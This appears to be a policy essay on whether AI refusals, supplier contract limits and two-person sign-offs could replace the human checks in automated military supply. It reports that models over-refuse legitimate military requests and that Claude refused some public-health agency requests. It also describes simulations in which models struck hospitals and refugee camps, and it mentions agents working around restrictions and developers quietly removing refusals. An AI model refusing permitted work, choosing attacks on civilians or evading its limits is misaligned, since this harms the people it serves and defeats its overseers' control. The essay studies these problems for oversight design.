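China shows how much a ruler may want loyal machines, and why they may disappoint him. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior commanders with substantial operational experience, were under investigation. That left only one of the six officers whom Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) infers that Xi carried out the purges because he distrusts human commanders, and is investing in AI because he hopes machines can make up for their loss. But the military's official newspaper rejects replacing commanders, and the number of its articles that reserve the final decision for a person rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

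Lim's main objection is that logistics and personnel software depends on reports from people, and frightened people report what the leader wants to hear. Suppose a regiment has 60 working trucks but reports 100 because its last honest commander lost his job. A perfectly obedient program will plan to move the regiment in 100 trucks, and 40 of them will not start. The newspaper mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, though Lim found no article that linked it to the purges. Sensors on the trucks would remove much of this problem, and Lim accepts that systems fed by sensors are less exposed to it. Until such sensors are in place, false reports would hamper the country's defence as badly as they hamper a tyrant.

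### Foot-dragging as a failure of civilian control

The political scientist Peter Feaver gives the best-known reason not to rely on refusers. *Armed Servants* (2003) treats elected leaders as an employer and the military as an agent that knows more about the job. Feaver calls it working when the military does what the leaders want, and shirking when it pursues its own preferences. Officers shirk when they exaggerate what an operation would cost so that leaders drop it, leak plans to the press, or carry out a policy so slowly that it never takes effect. Feaver thinks civilians have a right to be wrong, because voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision but not a general.

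Feaver models the choice formally. In a simplified version, an officer gains G from shirking, superiors notice with probability p, and the punishment costs the officer C. Shirking pays if

G > p × C

Suppose someone gains 10 units of benefit from shirking and loses 40 if punished. Shirking is worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment is below 25%. A system that tracks every truck and every unanswered message might raise that chance from 10% to 50%, removing the incentive to shirk. In Feaver's theory of civilian control, that is a success because an elected government gets the policy it ordered. But a person who quietly delays an unlawful order faces the same calculation. The tracking system cannot distinguish this delay from shirking, so the person must value following their conscience much more before they will act on it.

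Officials sometimes quietly resist lawful policies. In November 2020 James Jeffrey, the retiring US envoy for Syria, told Defense One that his team had played "shell games" to hide from American leaders how many troops were there. President Trump had wanted to withdraw them, and the real number was well above the roughly 200 he had agreed to leave. Many people thought withdrawal would be a mistake, and Jeffrey considered the outcome a success. But Trump was the one voters had elected, and the next official who hides troop numbers from a president may have worse judgment than Jeffrey.

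Human checkpoints in military support work can also obstruct legitimate deployments at home. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort the students in. Many white Arkansans opposed this, and presumably some of the Guard's drivers and clerks did too. If they had held up the trucks, they would have helped keep the school segregated.

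Refusing an unlawful order is different from resisting a policy. A soldier who will not shoot at a peaceful crowd is obeying the law, which also binds the commander. A soldier who thinks that troops should not patrol a city may say so to superiors, or leave when the law allows, but has no right to make the patrol fail. It also matters whether the objection is open, because a court can judge an open refusal. If a clerk deliberately loses a form instead, the public cannot find out whether the clerk was protecting the constitution or acting on a private opinion. It can be hard to tell whether someone is refusing an unlawful order or resisting a policy, particularly when judges disagree about whether the order is lawful.

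### US deployments in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, President Trump took control of about 4,000 members of the California National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 Marines, during protests over immigration raids. On 12 June Judge Charles Breyer ruled the takeover of the Guard unlawful. An appeals court suspended the ruling the same day and a week later let the president keep control. A Guard driver who tried to follow the law would have got two opposite answers from judges within eight days.

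Poor support did not stop the deployment. Photographs from the first days showed soldiers sleeping on bare floors, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, complained that they had arrived without fuel, food or water. The arithmetic for a short operation suggests that a few thousand soldiers in a rich city can manage for a while with poor support.

Some members of the Guard objected. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that at least one company commander and one battalion commander who objected to the mission had moved to other work. Objecting took them off the mission but did not stop it. The newspaper also reported that 72 soldiers' enlistments were due to end during the deployment, and that two of those soldiers had left and 55 did not plan to extend. Leaving is lawful and may shrink the force over time, but it does not stop a deployment already under way. In October, two members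 of the Illinois Guard, both then candidates for office, said publicly that they would refuse to deploy in Chicago. They were stating an intention, and no mass refusal is known to have occurred in these deployments in 2025.

A general's objection had a little more effect. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops in Los Angeles, objected to an early plan for soldiers to support an immigration operation in MacArthur Park, because he expected large crowds there. According to Breyer's later ruling, a Border Patrol chief then questioned Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation took place on 7 July instead, and the soldiers mostly stayed in their vehicles. Sherman's testimony was also part of the evidence for Breyer's ruling in September that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law.

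Governors and judges did more than soldiers to limit the deployments. In August 2025 Phil Scott, the Republican governor of Vermont, exercised his right to decline a request to send Guard troops to Washington, though several other Republican governors sent theirs. In October Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the use of the Oregon Guard in Portland. When the government tried to use Guard troops from other states, she blocked them too. On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to let the government deploy the Guard in Chicago while the case continued. It found that the statute the president had relied on probably applies only where the regular military could legally enforce the law but would not be enough to do so. Eight days later Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

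In Washington, by contrast, an appeals court let the deployment continue after Judge Jia Cobb ruled it unlawful in November 2025, and the government extended it through 2026. The president has more authority in the capital because it is not a state, so a clerk who had refused to process those soldiers' orders might well have been obstructing a lawful deployment.

Automating supply would still have left the governors and the judges as checks, because the Pentagon does not control them. But a court order has an effect only if the troops' commanders obey it. Human staff can stop the next convoy when a lawyer phones headquarters, whereas an automated supply system would keep sending fuel until someone with access to it changed its instructions to comply with the ruling.

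## Software limits, suppliers and required sign-offs as replacement checks

An armed force that automates a clerk's job could put another check in the clerk's place. The software could decline unlawful orders, the company that supplies it could limit its use, or the law could require certain people to sign before anything moves. The same four questions apply to each: whether it can recognise a bad order from the information available to it, whether it is independent of the person giving the order, whether it can stop the action, and whether someone can remove it quietly.

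The human checks often failed these tests too. A fuel handler, for example, knows little about the target, answers to the commander and is easy to replace. But a commander cannot get rid of 2,000 fuel handlers without anyone noticing. A replacement check could easily do better on the first three tests but be much easier to remove unnoticed.

### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents for government and other high-stakes work to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code, as older proposals required, because language models can already read laws and reason about them. They also want the law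 to place duties directly on AI agents, much as it places duties on companies.

Suppose a court rules at noon that a deployment in the capital is unlawful, and an hour later an officer tells an AI supply agent to send the troops 50,000 rounds. Ordinary supply software would send the ammunition, but a law-following agent would find the ruling, decline the order and explain why. The agent would also have to track later rulings. In the California National Guard case, an agent that missed the appeals court's suspension of the first ruling could have blocked an order it should have carried out.

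The agent also needs a rule about whose reading of the law to follow. If it follows the government's legal opinions, it will be no stricter than the government's lawyers, and it would accept the classified memo on strikes against drug traffickers. If it interprets the law itself, the developer who trained it gains influence over which military orders go ahead.

The agent can also judge only what it sees. An officer could lie to it about the purpose of an order, or split a job among several agents so that each gets a harmless part. Each agent would then know as little as the fuel handler does. An armed force could avoid some of this by letting the agent read the target folder.

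Besides refusing, a machine could report war crimes or obstruct them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested around 2009 that robots working beside soldiers could watch for war crimes by either side and report them, and that soldiers might behave better as a result. A drone might also obstruct a massacre, for example by warning the victims, but this is much riskier than reporting. A false report leads to a needless investigation, while a drone that wrongly obstructs its own side in a firefight could get soldiers killed, and an enemy might fake an atrocity to provoke the drone into interfering. A drone that only reports could send its pictures straight to an inspector outside the chain of command, though a commander could still choose where it flies.

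### How often models decline

The few published measurements suggest that language models often decline legitimate military requests and sometimes choose unlawful actions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald and colleagues put questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces to 34 models. The highest rate of outright refusal was 98.2%. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, and they regard these refusals as a fault because a soldier may urgently need to know, for example, how an enemy's bomb works.

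Refusals have also caused trouble in practice. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets models choose. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six nations for 14 turns, with up to three actions per nation each turn. The 30 possible actions included strikes on five purely civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one nation struck a civilian target in 16.7% of simulations with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Llama 3.1. Estimated civilian deaths per strike on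 civilian or mixed-use targets, such as power stations, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

The rates per decision are much lower. A game had up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, or about 1.4% of actions. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, or 0.4%. Both rates are still far too high, since 70 acceptable decisions do not excuse an attack on a refugee camp. However, these models are now old, and listing a refugee camp as a target in the menu may have implied that attacking it was acceptable. The test also measured what models choose for themselves, which may differ from how they respond to an unlawful order.

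Even with a much better model, most refused orders would be lawful, because almost all orders are lawful. Suppose one supply order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and, almost certainly, the unlawful one. Staff who routinely override refusals of lawful orders will probably override the refusal of the unlawful one too. Software refusals therefore work best when the order goes to a person with enough time to examine it.

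Developers can remove refusals from a model, and AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions on what they may do. Removed refusals are hard to notice, because an officer using the model cannot see that it now accepts orders it would previously have declined. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon may only have wanted a model that answers legitimate questions, but the public learned of the request only because The Intercept had sued for the documents.

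To make it harder to remove the software limits secretly, an inspector could give every new version the same few hundred test orders, some lawful and some plainly criminal, and report the refusal rate for each kind to Congress. The inspector would have to keep the orders secret so that nobody could train a model to pass the test.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict by contract how customers use its software. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for other customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

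Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law and Pentagon leaders should set the limits. Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to phone in real time for any exception to the company's two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

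On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The label is a legal category meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as dangerous and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, and the war with Iran began on 28 February.

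Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court in Washington cited the war in April when it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude once the Pentagon had it, but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

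On 25 September the Washington court upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users wanted done. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's political views. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that would fit the models of Anthropic's rivals equally well.

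On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label stands under the second law.

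Anthropic's rivals accepted broader terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), for what DW quotes the Pentagon as calling "lawful operational use". Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* says Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI said its deal also included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders can hardly judge who is right. According to Warren's letter, the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about the limits in these contracts.

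### What suppliers can see and stop

Anthropic's limits existed only as written terms. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

Microsoft had more practical power over a customer because it ran the servers. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September, after a review, the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere by then. Microsoft could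 have switched these services off at any time, but it had not known what the unit was storing. It said it does not read customers' data, and it credited The Guardian's reporting.

Both customers could find other suppliers. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by 10 September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. The switch therefore took about half a year, and the Pentagon could keep using Claude in the meantime. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal stopped any operation.

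Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model. Having several suppliers protects an armed force against a company that fails, falls behind or makes unreasonable demands. It also makes any one supplier's refusal nearly useless. If each of eight suppliers has an independent 70% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

Suppliers are outside the chain of command, but they depend on the government for contracts and permits. Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A rival watching the dispute may decide not to ask for limits, and then no public dispute would reveal that a limit was missing.

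### Is a company a legitimate check?

America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues against supplier-imposed limits on democratic grounds: officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and a supplier that can withhold or alter technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Amodei is unelected, and a company with different views from his could use the same power to weaken a country that was defending itself, much as a manufacturer can gradually ground an ally's jets by withholding updates.

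On the other hand, companies routinely decide what to sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon had operated under Anthropic's two limits for months before it objected. If a government can punish a supplier for declining a sale, that power over private citizens also needs a check. The argument about elected officials is also weaker for domestic surveillance, because the people being watched include voters and opposition politicians.

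The legitimacy of a limit depends on how the company sets and applies it. Publishing limits beforehand and letting the customer go elsewhere is an ordinary commercial choice, but a company that grants exceptions by phone during an operation is taking part in command without the intelligence that commanders have. Michael's objection to the phone calls was therefore stronger than his objection to the limits themselves. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the customer whichever supplier it used and leave companies little to decide.

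### The two-person rule

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the codes in the order and then turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach at once. Normally a second pair in another centre must do the same before a missile can launch.

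The two-person rule works well against one officer who goes mad or turns traitor. It does little against a bad order from the top, because the officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973, while training for missile duty, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Both officers also belong to the same chain of command, so the second is not a very independent check on the first.

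Required checks can also become less reliable over time. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours nobody realised the warheads were missing. Several people should have inspected the missiles along the way, but they skipped the inspection or did it carelessly, apparently trusting that someone else had done it.

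### Sign-offs for an automated munitions supply chain

Directive 3000.09 does not require sign-offs for ammunition deliveries, because it covers only weapons. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a requirement with an unbuilt design for the Brazilian armed forces. A person would have to approve any recommendation that affects operational or weapon systems, while agents doing administrative work could only write reports and analyses. A system that moves thousands of tonnes of ammunition cannot wait for a person to approve every crate, so it needs a rule between these two.

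Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 ammunition deliveries a day to an army in the field and to bases at home. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the system could sort the deliveries by risk.

| What the system wants to do | Times a day | Who must agree | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a known unit its usual ammunition in usual amounts | 900 | The receiving unit | None |
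| Send a new type, an unusually large amount, or to a new place | 90 | A release officer | 5 minutes |
| Send live ammunition for an operation at home, or change the priority weights or these rules | 10 | The release officer and an outside officer | 15 minutes each |

A routine delivery needs only a short message from the unit, which lets the supply sergeant once again refuse the delivery or correct the stock figure. If jamming cuts a unit off, the system could keep sending it the usual amounts for three days. The strictest row includes changes to the settings because anyone who changes a priority weight can redirect hundreds of deliveries at once.

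Someone other than the commander who wants the ammunition, such as an inspector general, should control the outside officer's assignments and promotions. Both officers should see what the ammunition is for and, for domestic operations, the legal basis. This lets more people learn of secret plans, so the design requires it for only ten decisions a day.

Auditors would also examine a random 5% of the routine deliveries, or 45 a day. A single improper delivery would have only a 5% chance of being audited, but if someone diverted 50 deliveries, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was audited (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Audits are therefore much better at catching theft or a secret build-up than at stopping one shipment.

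An officer who objects would pause the delivery for up to 30 minutes and record a reason. A senior officer could then overrule the objection by signing for the decision. For the ten strictest decisions, that senior officer would have to come from outside the commander's chain of command, and the inspector general and the relevant congressional committees would automatically receive notice. The law should protect an officer who objects in good faith, even if mistakenly, from losing a post or a promotion. Since the objection is open and temporary, an officer cannot use it to secretly block a lawful policy.

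The program that sorts the deliveries should come from a different company than the planning software. Otherwise one faulty update could both create a bad delivery and label it routine. Outside inspectors would receive tamper-evident logs and a daily count for each row of the table. If the count of strict reviews fell from ten to zero, they would know to ask why. Congress would have to put these rules in a statute, since Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive a department policy.

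### The cost in staff and delay

Two review posts staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts need six people a day. The audits take 15 hours a day at 20 minutes each, and five objections at an hour each add 5 more. If a person can do six hours of careful work a day, those 20 hours require four people. Keeping ten people on duty each day takes about 17 on the payroll, to cover days off, leave and training. Three more to maintain the logs and test the reviewers bring the total to 20. At $150,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year.

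By the same calculation, an older system in which a clerk spent ten minutes and an officer five on every delivery would need about 70 people. The design therefore keeps most of the savings from automation. Receiving units would also spend about a minute on each routine delivery, or 15 hours a day in total.

If orders arrive at random through the day, an unusual delivery would wait about 8 minutes on average, including the review, and one in the strictest row would wait about 18. This delay hardly matters when a delivery takes three days, but it can matter a great deal to a battery under attack. A release officer should therefore be able to send ammunition to units in combat abroad at once and have a second person review the decision within a day. Inspectors would need to track how often this happens, so that the emergency procedure doesn't become routine, as it would if it covered a third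 of all deliveries.

A major battle would strain the design much more. If unusual deliveries rose from 90 to 900 in a day, reviewing them would take 75 hours, but one release officer's post provides only 24 hours. By the end of the day, more than 600 deliveries would be waiting. The army would need about a dozen trained people in reserve or have to accept fewer checks when the fighting is heaviest.

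### When a signature becomes a rubber stamp

Without a minimum review time, the same officers could clear all 900 deliveries by spending 96 seconds on each. Every delivery would still have a signature, and the commander could truthfully say that a human had approved it. A minimum time prevents such quick approvals, but it cannot ensure careful review, because an officer may open the file, wait five minutes and press the button without thinking about the delivery.

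Braga and colleagues propose measuring how often people override the system and how long they take to approve. Both measures help, but neither is enough, because a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may have received only sound orders. To tell these cases apart, an inspector could slip 20 orders with serious faults into each reviewer's queue every month, with a lock that prevents any real delivery. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults has about a 1% chance of finding fewer than 15 of the 20, compared with 98% for one who catches only half. A low score is therefore good evidence that a reviewer is approving orders without properly checking them, though officers who suffer from automation bias may need better information or more time rather than punishment.

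Adding a third signature would probably not help, because each person may look less carefully if two others are also looking. Giving reviewers fewer deliveries to check is usually better. If they miss planted faults because they see 90 deliveries a day, the army could reclassify the 60 least risky as routine and give the release officer 15 minutes for each of the other 30. This change would need two signatures, since a commander could use the same argument to reclassify the deliveries that most need a second look.
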